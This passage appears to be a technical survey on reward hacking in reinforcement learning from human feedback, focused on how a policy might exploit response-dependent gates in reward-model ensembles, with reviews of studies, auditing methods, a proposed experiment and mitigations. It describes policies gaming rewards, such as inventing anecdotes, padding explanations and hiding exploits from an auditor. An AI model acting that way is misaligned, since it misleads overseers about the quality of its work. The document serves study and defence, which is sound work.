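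On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then declined sharply. With enough policies, the combined policies improved and then leveled off. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed three policies, while Zephyr and Mistral models with 7 billion needed two. The best Llama result was a win rate of 76.1% against the starting model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods meant to prevent overoptimization. Using more policies than necessary hurt Zephyr and Mistral because each policy had less data to learn from.

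These results support caution as a remedy for overoptimization, but they can't show whether a policy exploits changing weights. Each policy trains on its own fixed data, and the combination happens only afterward. The policies never receive a reward from the ensemble, so nothing in training pushes them to adapt to it.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that cautious training before reinforcement learning, meaning DPO with a high β, made later reward hacking worse. β is the coefficient that keeps a policy close to its reference model. The result appears to conflict with the findings above, but this kind of caution is unrelated to the worst-case score.

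Sahoo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further against the uniform mean of three smaller reward models. They tracked the reward and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and divided each by its value at the start. Whenever the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy, they counted the difference as damage:

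| DPO β | Total damage | Average disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The ordering fits the claim, but the evidence is weak. Three values would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty's strength during reinforcement learning also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policy.

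The way the damage was scaled causes a further problem. For most of training, the scaled reward was below the scaled accuracy, and in the run with the lowest β the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests a division by almost zero. The formula divides by the starting value plus about 0.00000012, so an accuracy that began at 0 and later reached 36% would produce −3 million. If that happened, the lowest-β run could show damage only when its accuracy was back at 0, which would keep its total damage low whatever the policy was doing.

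The mechanism that Sahoo and colleagues propose is also doubtful. They argue that a high β reduces the variety of the policy's outputs, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the measured entropy was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and their proof concludes that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The paper gives a reason to measure how a starting policy behaves under the ensemble, but not to avoid KL penalties. It doesn't directly test steering, because it used a uniform mean, which kept the weights fixed.

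### A router inside the reward model: UMM-RM

Fu and Xue's experiments come closest to testing whether a policy exploits input-dependent weights. They worry that a policy may exploit an expert that the router keeps choosing for certain inputs. They build a reward model with such a router, merge its experts into an ordinary network, and train policies against both the routed and merged versions.

The model starts as an ordinary language model after supervised fine-tuning. In each layer they convert, Fu and Xue copy the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, into eight identical experts. One is a shared expert that is always active. The other seven are routed experts, and for each token the router picks m of them, with m set to 2, 4 or 6. The output of the layer is

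α · E₀(u) + (1 − α) · Σ πₑ · Eₑ(u)

where u is the token's vector, E₀ is the shared expert, the sum runs over the chosen experts, and their weights πₑ add up to one. With α = 0.75, the router controls only a quarter of the weight in each layer. It can still have a large influence on the reward, since an expert with a small weight may produce a large output.

These weights depend on the response because the router takes its tokens as input. But the experts are blocks inside one network, and none of them scores the response on its own. Each layer's mixture feeds into the next layer, and only the last layer's output is used to compute the reward. The reward is therefore not a weighted average of member scores, so the formula for the steering term does not apply.

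After training the experts on preference data, Fu and Xue merge them by averaging their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and the seven routed experts split the remaining 0.25 according to weights learned from 1,000 preference pairs. Those weights start equal and train for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If this stage used Adam, as the other stages did, each logit could move by only about 0.02. The seven weights would then stay within about 4% of one another, so the merge would average the routed experts almost equally.

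Averaging experts' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose one expert multiplies its input by 2 and then by 2 again, while another multiplies by 0 both times. For an input of 1, their outputs are 4 and 0, which average 2. A merged expert with their averaged parameters multiplies by 1 twice and gives 1. Merging can therefore dampen an extreme expert more than averaging outputs would, though Fu and Xue describe this kind of smoothing as intended but not guaranteed.

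The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. In the October 2026 revision of the paper, the KL coefficient was 0.01 and the gold model was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first version, from December 2025, used no KL penalty and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gold model, so its curves aren't directly comparable. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), an ordinary reward model showed the familiar pattern in which its own score tended to rise while the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the gold reward also declined after its peak but finished well above the ordinary model's.

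The comparison that matters most here is between the merged and unmerged versions, because only the unmerged version has a router during PPO. The results were mixed:

| Routed experts active per token | Gold reward with the merged model | Gold reward with the router still active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Higher earlier in training, then fairly stable | Lower early in training |
| 6 | Higher peak, then a decline | Generally rising throughout |

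If exploitation of the router were the main problem, removing the router should have helped with both four and six active experts. With six, however, gold reward kept rising only for the policy trained against the router, possibly because choosing six of seven experts leaves little room for a bad choice. Two active experts would be the most revealing setting, because the router's choice is most concentrated there, but Fu and Xue discuss the PPO comparison only for four and six. Routing also worked best on fixed data with two active experts, where the unmerged model reached 59.8% accuracy on harmlessness comparisons, the best result in the study.

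Merging removes the router and averages the experts' parameters at the same time, so even a clear win for the merged model would not have proved that policies exploit routers. A cleaner control would keep the experts separate and give them constant weights, removing only their dependence on the text.

A further experiment shows that a policy can exploit the experts without a router. Fu and Xue varied the shared expert's weight, α, in merged models built with six active experts. At α = 0.1, where the routed experts made up 90% of the merged weight, the proxy reward rose substantially late in training while the gold reward fell. The weights in this model were constant, so the policy must have exploited errors in the merged network itself. The final gold reward was highest at α = 0.5 and lowest at α = 0.9, while α = 0.75 gave the highest peak.

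Fu and Xue also trained policies against ensembles of four ordinary reward models and asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare their responses. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy trained with the merged model won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent's reward | Merged model, 4 active experts (won / lost) | Merged model, 6 active experts (won / lost) |
|---|---|---|
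| Uniform mean | 11.8 / 17.1 | 22.0 / 17.6 |
| Worst-case score | 27.0 / 9.6 | 28.3 / 11.5 |
| Variance-penalized score | 16.5 / 9.6 | 23.9 / 13.7 |

The policy trained on the uniform mean was the hardest to beat, and the one trained on the worst-case score was the easiest. This result agrees more with Eisenstein and colleagues than with Coste and colleagues, although Fu and Xue mostly followed the Coste training setup. Like Eisenstein and colleagues, they trained their reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. The ranking is indirect because the three ensemble policies did not face each other.

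All of these reward models were weak. With six active experts, the merged TinyLlama model was between 57.6% and 60.8% accurate on three preference datasets, and the ordinary reward model was 44.6% accurate on helpfulness, which is worse than chance. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a gold model trained this way missed some overoptimization.

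### Rewards that keep their gate during training

Three other experiments trained a policy while a gate was active. LASeR and BayesianRouter reported benchmark gains but did not track proxy reward against gold reward. Llama 2-Chat had a response-dependent switch, but Meta checked the combined reward as a whole. None of the three separated the effect of changing weights from the effect of better or worse member scores.

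*Adversarial Reward Auditing* tests a gate that reads the response, although it covers only one reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) first trains an auditor to tell good responses from exploits, while a second model learns to evade it. During PPO, the reward is

R_gated(x, y) = R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where A is the auditor's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the response is genuine, and γ sets how harshly the gate acts on doubt. This is a two-member ensemble in disguise. One member is the reward model, with weight A^γ, and the other gives every response a score of 0.

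Suppose R is 3, γ is 1, and a rewrite raises A from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing R. The reward rises from 0.6 to 2.4, and the entire gain of 1.8 is steering. The policy gets the same gain whether the rewrite removes an exploit, as the designers want, or only hides it from the auditor.

The auditor stays frozen during PPO. The paper argues that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a model trained to evade it. This is reasonable for the tricks that model found, but a policy trained for longer or on other prompts may find different ones, and a frozen auditor can't learn from them.

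The formula also rewards the policy for looking suspicious when reward model scores are negative, which can happen because preference data don't determine the scores' offset. For example, if an honest response and an exploit both score −2, and the auditor gives them confidences of 1 and 0.1, the honest response earns −2 and the exploit earns −0.2. Shifting the scores so that they can't fall below 0 prevents this.

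In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) use a reward model that learns from recordings of simulated robots doing a task well. Each expert in the model compresses and reconstructs the robot's state, and a gate weights the experts according to that state, which the policy can influence through its actions. The reward is high when the reconstruction is good. Earlier experiments had found that this model also gives high rewards to states unlike anything in the recordings.

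Malomgré and Simoens search for such states before training and add "patches" that lower the reward around them. Policies then train on the learned reward plus the task's own reward. With patches, the average return for a four-legged robot called Ant rose from 3,974 to 4,816. The average also rose in three of the other four environments and was almost unchanged in the last. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 1,099 and 594 for Ant over five runs each. They are evidence that errors in a learned reward can limit a policy's performance, but not that the policy gained anything by moving the gate.

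The design of the patches creates a new opportunity for steering. Each patch belongs to one expert, and the total reduction in reward is proportional to

S(s) = Σₑ wₑ(s) · pₑ(s), capped at 1

where s is the state, wₑ is the gate's weight on expert e, and pₑ is the combined strength of that expert's patches near s. Suppose that only one expert has a patch there, with a strength of 1. If that expert has a weight of 0.9, S is 0.9. If the policy finds a similar state to which the gate gives the expert a weight of 0.2, S falls to 0.2, even at the same distance from the patch's center. This follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test for it. Patches that apply to every expert would close the gap.

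*Multi-Reward Hacking*, whose correctness gate outperformed a simple sum, also tested smaller fixed weights for the easy reward. These delayed the collapse in correctness but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. In image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested gates that decide when certain rewards apply, including rewards meant to discourage reward hacking. The gates' effect depended on which reward they controlled.

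*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) provides the most detailed log of a gate during training. It trains agents using a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow an action. The paper's gate sets how much each comparison counts in training, rather than choosing between reward models. Comparisons are sorted into three bins by the size of their margin, and the paper records the weights through successive phases of training.

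The log shows that such weights can drift. In one variant, the average weight on the bin with the largest margins fell to about 0.67 between iterations 28 and 39, while in the full method it stayed at its maximum from iteration 29 onward. Total weight was a poor guide to performance, since a competing method gave comparisons a total weight of about 263 per iteration, against 183 for the full method, but performed worse.

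The paper also makes two copies of a run in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science tasks, and holds the bin weights constant in each copy from iteration 13 onward. One copy counts every comparison fully, and the other counts only those with the largest margins. Everything else stays the same, so comparing the copies with the original run isolates the effect of letting the weights change after that point. No comparable experiment exists for a gate between reward models. In such an experiment, the copy with constant weights would keep the same reward models and their errors, but the policy's outputs could not change the weights.

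## Test a training run for steering

An auditor can look for steering in a finished run if its developers saved the members' scores and weights. These data show how much of the reward depended on changes in the weights. The auditor can then use a gold score and human readers to check whether those changes were justified. To learn whether the changes affected what the policy learned, the auditor needs a second policy, trained in the same way but with weights it cannot change.

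### Log every score and weight

The log should hold the prompt, the response, the training step, every member's score and weight, and the final reward. A run with 256 responses per step and 300 steps produces 76,800 responses. With five members, the scores and weights add 768,000 numbers, which take up far less space than the text. The scores must be logged after any rescaling, as the gate combines them. The auditor can then multiply the logged weights by the logged scores and add them up. If the result differs from the reward used in training, the log is missing a step in the reward calculation.

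A hard router runs only the member it picks, so there are no scores from the others. The auditor can run those members later on a random sample. A 5% sample of the run above is 3,840 responses.

Training prompts change from step to step, and a different mix of prompts can shift the weights even if the policy hasn't changed. The auditor therefore also needs the starting model and each saved checkpoint to answer a fixed set of held-out prompts several times. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar routine when training policies against ensembles of five reward models, recording the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence on held-out prompts at each validation. For a gated run, the auditor should record the weights as well.

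### Rescore the responses with the starting weights

For each held-out prompt x, let w̄ᵢ(x) be the average weight that the gate gave member i on the starting model's responses. The frozen-weight reward of any response y is

F(x, y) = Σᵢ w̄ᵢ(x) · rᵢ(x, y)

Let R₀ and F₀ be the average gated and frozen-weight rewards of the starting model's responses, and Rₜ and Fₜ those of a later checkpoint. The gain in reward then splits into

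Rₜ − R₀ = (Fₜ − F₀) + [(Rₜ − Fₜ) − (R₀ − F₀)]

The part in round brackets, Fₜ − F₀, is the gain that remains under the starting weights. The part in square brackets is the gain that depended on the weights changing. It equals the average steering term between starting and later responses, minus its value before training.

That starting value is often not zero. Suppose the starting model writes responses A and B from the earlier example equally often. The members' average weights are then 0.45 and 0.55, which makes R₀ 0.725 and F₀ 0.62. The difference of 0.105 exists before any training because the gate gives the lenient member more weight on the responses that member scores highest. If an auditor doesn't subtract this difference, the test will falsely detect steering at step 0.

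The following logs are invented. All responses in a row are alike, so the starting difference is zero.

| Prompts (members) | Step | Member scores | Weights | Gated reward | Frozen-weight reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (general / coding) | 0 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Coding (general / coding) | 200 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
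| History (strict / fiction) | 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| History (strict / fiction) | 200 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Health (strict / general) | 0 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Health (strict / general) | 200 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The gated reward rises on all three kinds of prompt. On the health prompts, the full gain of 0.30 remains when the reward is computed with the starting weights, while the gold score falls. This is ordinary overoptimization, since the gain didn't come from changes in the gate's weights.

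The steering part of the gain is 0.42 on the coding prompts and 0.56 on the history prompts, and without it both rewards would have fallen. On the coding prompts, the policy replaced a vague description with working code, so the gate was correct to shift weight to the coding member. On the history prompts, the policy replaced an honest admission of ignorance with an invented anecdote, and the shift in weights was not justified. Only the gold score distinguishes the two cases.

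The auditor should average the scores for each kind of prompt separately. Averaged over all three kinds, the gold score rises from 0.48 to 0.52, so the run looks slightly better than its starting point. Each estimate also needs an error margin. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts, the standard error of an average is about 0.014.

Rescoring applies fixed weights to responses that the policy learned to write under input-dependent weights. Even with more data, it can't show whether a policy trained with fixed weights from the start would have found other responses that scored just as high.

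### Compare with a gold score

No analysis of the training log can replace the gold score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response. The proof compares a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The training procedure receives only the checker's verdicts, so with the same random choices it produces the same responses, updates and logs in both cases. Any alarm based on the log alone therefore goes off in both cases or in neither. The proof doesn't cover alarms that also use outside knowledge, such as an understanding of what the task requires, because that knowledge can rule out one of the two cases.

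The theorem assumes a checker that never rejects a correct response, but the reasoning also applies to a gated reward. Member scores, weights and steering terms all come from the reward system, and none of them would change if the true quality of the responses were different.

Moya and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

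They then added to training a correction that used the true labels of randomly chosen accepted responses. The share of test responses that were correct was 97.2% when all accepted responses were labeled and 95.2% when a quarter were. The audit labels contained no errors and the task had only one planted shortcut, so a real run may need many more labels.

Few developers have perfect labels for open-ended answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores the policy's responses with a panel of three strong language models from different companies, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel never influences training. Each model agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the paper still treats the panel as a better reference, not as the truth.

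The size of the gap between proxy and gold scores means little, since one judge may be stricter than the other. *Rubric Dropout* therefore checks whether the two curves move apart during training. A constant bias in either judge cannot cause this, but a bias toward a particular style can. If the gold judge also gives vivid anecdotes higher scores, its score will rise along with the fiction member's, and the auditor will mistake the disguise for an improvement. Human readers help protect against this mistake.

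### Read the responses that gained most from moved weights

Reviewers can't check every response, and the size of a weight shift is a poor guide to which ones they should read, because a large shift between members that agree on a response doesn't raise its reward.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, studied a similar choice in a reward model with 20 members and a prompt-only gate. They wanted examples that show what each member contributes. When they picked the pairs of responses on which a member had the most weight, that member and the full model preferred the same response 78% of the time. When they picked pairs by the weight multiplied by the gap between the member's two scores, the figure was 93%. For steering, the matching quantity is

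s(x, y) = Σᵢ (wᵢ(x, y) − w̄ᵢ(x)) · rᵢ(x, y)

which is the reward that the response gained from weights that differ from the starting average. Readers should take the responses with the highest values, plus a random sample of the rest.

The two samples need different weights in the totals. Suppose a checkpoint wrote 2,000 responses, and readers take the 50 with the highest s and a random 100 of the other 1,950. They find 30 disguises among the 50 and 5 among the 100. The raw share is 35 out of 150, or 23%. But each response in the random sample represents 19.5 responses, so the estimate for the checkpoint is 30 + 5 · 19.5 = 127.5 disguises, or 6.4%.

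Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for reading the responses in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in a language-model judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. Five of them read 120 responses from before, around and after the point where exploitation began. They read the responses in random order, without knowing the training step or the reward, and marked the shortcut in each as absent, weak or dominant. Pairs of readers gave the same mark 85% of the time, and all five agreed on 71% of the responses.

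For a gate, the readers could check whether each response contains the kind of content that the favored member is meant to judge, and whether it is a better answer than the starting model's. Working code meets both criteria, while an invented anecdote in reply to a factual question meets neither. If a response is better but lacks that kind of content, the gate made a mistake that did no harm this time.

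In doubtful cases, the auditor can have another model restate the response plainly, keeping the same claims, and then score both versions. For the railway anecdote, this test would show that 3.5 points came from the storytelling alone.

Readers should also see early and late responses to the same prompt side by side. A storytelling opening may look harmless in one response but suspicious when every late response has it. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that comparing responses also helped automated monitors. Monitors that judged each response separately missed the exploitation in three of six runs. A language-model agent that compared checkpoints found it in all six and estimated the starting step to within 20 steps on average.

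### Estimate what a policy could find

Some of this work can happen before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward is known exactly. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and each request has ten features. A program checks all 124,416 possible requests to find the smallest sets of features that settle a decision, and the true reward compares these sets with the features the explanation cites. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies for 150 steps on seven kinds of flawed reward, while using the true reward to score every response.

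One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and one late example cited eight features where three mattered. At the end of one run, the flawed reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.871 on average. The padding did not make the explanations longer, so monitoring response length would not have revealed the problem.

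Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each reward's selection error on prepared texts of known quality. Selection error is the probability that the reward scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counted as half. The reward that led to padding had a selection error of 0.208. A reward that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, about chance level, and gave no learning signal on 137 of 150 steps because every response in a group got the same score.

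Selection errors did more damage when a reward overrated responses on average than when it underrated them. This pattern held when the team rebuilt the experiment in different software, but the damage was smaller. The padding reward had lowered true reward by about 0.22 in the original runs. In ten later runs it lowered true reward by between 0.02 and 0.10, and in three of those the loss was within two standard errors of zero. The audit can flag a risky reward, but it can't predict how much harm that reward will do. These results all come from small models on one artificial task.

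Rewards that had the wrong absolute values but mostly ranked responses correctly did little harm. One language-model judge initially scored explanations at 0.884 when the correct score was 0.731, yet the policy trained on it ended up performing as well as those trained on the exact reward. But when a response-dependent gate weights the ensemble members, the combined score can rank a poor answer above a good one even if every member ranks the two correctly, as the comparison with BayesianRouter showed. An auditor therefore needs to measure the selection error of the gated score on texts written in styles that change the weights.

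The exposure measure from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* accounts for whether the policy will ever write such texts, which selection error doesn't. It multiplies how often the starting policy writes a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues tested it on predictions they recorded before training. In six runs, they planted one pattern that the policy wrote more often and another that the judge accepted more often. Exposure correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit first in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure was right in three. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another before the policy moved to a different pattern, so patching a single steering trick may not help for long.

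A gate returns a continuous score, so exposure needs a small change. Lyu and colleagues offer a variant that also accounts for how GRPO standardizes rewards:

p · (a − q) / √(q · (1 − q))

Here p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, a is the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern, and q is its acceptance rate for all responses. For a gated reward, one can replace the acceptance rates with average rewards and the square root with the standard deviation σ:

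p · (R_pattern − R_all) / σ

The auditor computes this twice, once with gated rewards and once with frozen-weight rewards. A pattern with a positive first value and a negative second one gains only through steering. Suppose 40 of 4,000 sampled responses tell an invented fact as an anecdote. Their average reward is 0.83 with the gate and 0.34 with frozen weights, while the average of all responses is 0.62 and σ is 0.10 in both cases. The values are

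- with the gate: 0.01 · (0.83 − 0.62) / 0.10 = 0.021
- with frozen weights: 0.01 · (0.34 − 0.62) / 0.10 = −0.028

Training with the gate would reinforce the anecdotes, and training with fixed weights would suppress them. Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, the auditor should compute averages and standard deviations within each prompt before combining them.

This extension to gates is an untested derivation, and it needs a list of patterns. The 14 patterns in the original experiments were known in advance, but an auditor of a gate can find candidates by sorting the starting model's responses by s and looking for features that the top ones share. Sampling can miss rare patterns. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 responses, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, or about one response every five steps at 256 responses per step. It may still become common later in training, so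 the auditor should repeat the estimate on checkpoints.

### An experiment that isolates steering

The missing experiment would plant a known error in one ensemble member and train the same policy under four rewards: the uniform mean, the worst-case score, a prompt-only gate and a response-dependent gate. To plant the error, it could use the simple method of Wang, Hao and colleagues, who add a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever a response has a chosen feature and log the clean score separately.

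Suppose two members give the true quality of every response, except that the lenient one adds a bonus α for the feature. The feature might be an anecdotal style, and it lowers true quality by c. If the lenient member has weight w when the feature is present, using the feature changes the combined reward by

w · α − c

With α = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the feature gives a net gain in reward only if w is above 0.6. The response-dependent gate gives the lenient member a weight of 0.2 on ordinary responses and 0.8 on those with the feature. For each prompt, the prompt-only gate uses the average weights that the response-dependent gate gave the starting model's responses. The two ensembles then have the same members, the same errors and nearly the same starting weights, and differ only in whether a response can change the weights.

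| Reward | Weight on the lenient member when the feature is present | Change in reward from using the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mean | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Worst-case score | 0 | −0.30 |
| Prompt-only gate | about 0.2 | about −0.20 |
| Response-dependent gate | 0.8 | +0.10 |

With these values, the policy gains from using the feature under only one of the rewards. A second version with α = 0.8 would compare the size of the risk under each reward, since using the feature would then gain the policy 0.10 under the uniform mean and 0.34 under the response-dependent gate.

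The policy must be able to find the feature. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the policy didn't exploit two of the eight planted biases, possibly because it almost never wrote the rewarded text on those tasks. The experimenter should measure how often the starting model uses the feature and, if necessary, add it to 2% or 3% of the fine-tuning examples. An extra run with the lenient member alone serves as a positive control. The feature earns 0.20 in that run, so if the policy doesn't learn it there, its absence under the gate isn't evidence against steering.

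The runs also have to be long. In the six cases where exploitation occurred, it began between step 68 and step 478, and in three of them it began after step 300. It started latest for the two features that least often accompanied good answers, and a feature that lowers true quality also rarely accompanies them. After a short run, researchers could mistake a delay, like the one that smaller weights produced in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, for protection.

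At each checkpoint, the experimenter should record the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score, the share of responses with the feature and the average steering term. Policies trained on different rewards move away from the starting model at different speeds, so the four policies should be compared at KL values that all of them reached. The experimenter should also define a takeover in advance. Lyu and colleagues required a pattern's rate to rise by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

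Five seeds per reward would be a reasonable minimum. If the feature took over in all five runs with the response-dependent gate and in none of the five with the prompt-only gate, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 252. With three seeds per reward, the probability of the equivalent split would be 1 in 20.

Comparing prompts within each run would add evidence. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for every word such as "indeed" or "actually", but only gives the bonus on half of the prompts, which carry a superficial mark that the model can learn. A steering experiment could keep the bonus on all prompts and freeze the ensemble weights on half of them. If the feature spread only on prompts where the weights could change, the changing weights would be the likely cause. If it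 spread on all prompts, that would not count against steering, because the policy might have carried the habit over to the prompts with frozen weights.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The feature spreads only under the response-dependent gate, while its gold score and frozen-weight reward fall | The policy learned to steer |
| The feature spreads as much under the prompt-only gate | Something other than moving weights explains it |
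| The feature spreads in the positive control but not under the response-dependent gate, even in long runs | Evidence against steering for a gain of this size |
| The feature doesn't spread even in the positive control | The experiment did not test steering |

Training against a gate with hand-set weights tests whether a policy exploits a known weakness. Gates trained on preference data may have smaller weaknesses or none, so the experiment needs a second round with a learned gate, after an exposure estimate has identified which features change its weights.

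## Choose weights that are harder to exploit

To prevent steering, a developer can change the gate's inputs, how far the weights can move, or how much reward the policy can gain by moving them. Responses A and B from the earlier example can illustrate each option. The strict member correctly scores them at 0.6 and 0.2, while the lenient member scores them at 0.7 and 0.9. The gate gives the strict and lenient members weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on A, and 0.1 and 0.9 on B, so the ensemble scores B above A, 0.83 to 0.62.

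A fix should also keep what makes gates useful. In the coding example from the invented training log, a general member scored a vague description 0.5 and working code 0.3, and a coding member scored them 0.3 and 0.9. With the same two sets of weights, the gated ensemble correctly scored the code higher, 0.84 to 0.46. A scheme that ranks A above B but also ranks the vague description above the code would fix one error and introduce another.

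### Use the same weights for every response to a prompt

If the lenient member has the same weight w on both responses, A scores 0.6 + 0.1·w and B scores 0.2 + 0.7·w, so B wins only if w is above 2/3. A prompt-only gate that gives the lenient member a weight of 0.2 scores A 0.62 and B 0.34, and B's wording cannot change that weight. The gate can still fail if it wrongly gives the lenient member more than two thirds of the weight for that prompt.

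ArmoRM's gains on RewardBench show that prompt-only weights can improve accuracy on fixed data, but the expertise that the best answer needs may not be clear from the prompt. If the gate classifies the prompt as coding and gives the coding member 90% of the weight, the code wins 0.84 to 0.32. If it keeps that member's weight at 20%, the code loses 0.42 to 0.46. In this example, the code wins only when the coding member has more than a quarter of the weight.

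GRPO's groups of responses allow a compromise. The gate reads all n responses, and the developer averages its weights:

w̄ᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σⱼ wᵢ(x, yⱼ)

Every response in the group then gets the same weights, so no response can attract a more generous judge than its rivals. Suppose a share p of the group is B and the rest is A. The lenient member's average weight is

0.2 · (1 − p) + 0.9 · p = 0.2 + 0.7 · p

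This exceeds 2/3 when p exceeds 2/3. In a group of eight, A wins if there are up to five copies of B, and B wins if there are six or seven.

A small incentive to move the weights remains because each response contributes to the average, though the incentive shrinks as the group grows. In a group of eight, the first B raises the lenient member's weight from 0.2 to 0.2875, which narrows B's deficit against A from 0.28 to 0.23. Under the original gate, moving the weights turns the same deficit into a lead of 0.21.

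The danger is greater on prompts where the policy already favors B. If the policy writes B 1% of the time, a group of eight responses almost never contains six copies of B. If it writes B 70% of the time, B wins in about 49% of groups and A in 45%. Any further rise in B's share makes B more likely to win. An auditor should look for prompts where one style already dominates the starting model's responses.

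In the coding example, with group-shared weights, a single piece of working code in a group of eight raises the coding member's weight to 0.2875, which is enough for the code to win by 0.47 to 0.44. A developer could instead store the average weights from the starting model's responses and never update them. This stops the weights from drifting during training, but if the starting model wrote only vague descriptions, the stored weights would be 0.8/0.2 and the code would lose. No published training run appears to have tested group-shared weights, so these results have only been derived mathematically.

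### Limit how far the weights can move

A developer who wants the gate to keep reading each response separately can mix its score with the uniform mean:

R_mix = (1 − u) · R_gate + u · R_mean

With k members, this puts a floor of u/k under every weight and shrinks every steering term by the factor 1 − u. The gate prefers B by 0.21 and the uniform mean prefers A by 0.10, so B's lead is

0.21 · (1 − u) − 0.10 · u = 0.21 − 0.31 · u

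A wins only if u is above 0.21/0.31, or about 0.68. Each weight is then at least 0.34, which leaves the gate little influence. Clipping the gate's weights to between f and 1 − f restricts it at least as much, because A wins only if f is above 0.375, so both weights must stay between 0.375 and 0.625.

A large uniform share u also brings back errors that the gate had avoided. The lenient member greatly overrates response C, but the gate correctly ranked C below A, with scores of 0.56 and 0.62. The uniform mean ranked C first, with 0.80 to A's 0.65. In the mixture, C's lead over A is −0.06 + 0.21·u, so C outranks A once u exceeds about 0.29. No value of u ranks A above both B and C.

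Mixing in the worst-case score works better here:

R_mix = (1 − v) · R_gate + v · R_min

The worst-case score prefers A to B by 0.40, so B's lead is

0.21 · (1 − v) − 0.40 · v = 0.21 − 0.61 · v

Response A wins once v is above 0.21/0.61, or about 0.34. Response C loses to A at every value of v, because both the gate and the worst-case score rank it lower. Yan and colleagues' method similarly adds a worst-case term to the score of its most confident head.

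The table compares these schemes on all five responses. A should beat B and C, and the code should beat the vague description.

| Scheme | A | B | C | Vague description | Working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-dependent gate | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Weights fixed at 0.8/0.2 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Uniform mean | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Worst-case score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
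| Gate with 70% uniform mean | 0.641 | 0.634 | 0.728 | 0.418 | 0.672 |
| Gate with 40% worst-case score | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.496 | 0.396 | 0.624 |

Every comparison is correct only in the last row. This result depends on the chosen numbers, especially on the strict member scoring A, B and C correctly. The required share also grows with the lenient member's error. If that member scored B 1.5 instead of 0.9, the gate would prefer B by 0.75, and v would have to exceed 0.65. The uniform mean would then prefer B as well, so no value of u would reverse the preference.

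The right share therefore depends on the errors the policy finds. A developer can measure the mixture's accuracy at different shares, using labeled pairs from several checkpoints, and pick the most accurate share. Choosing the share only once, before training, is risky because the policy may later find larger errors.

### Let the gate withhold reward but not add it

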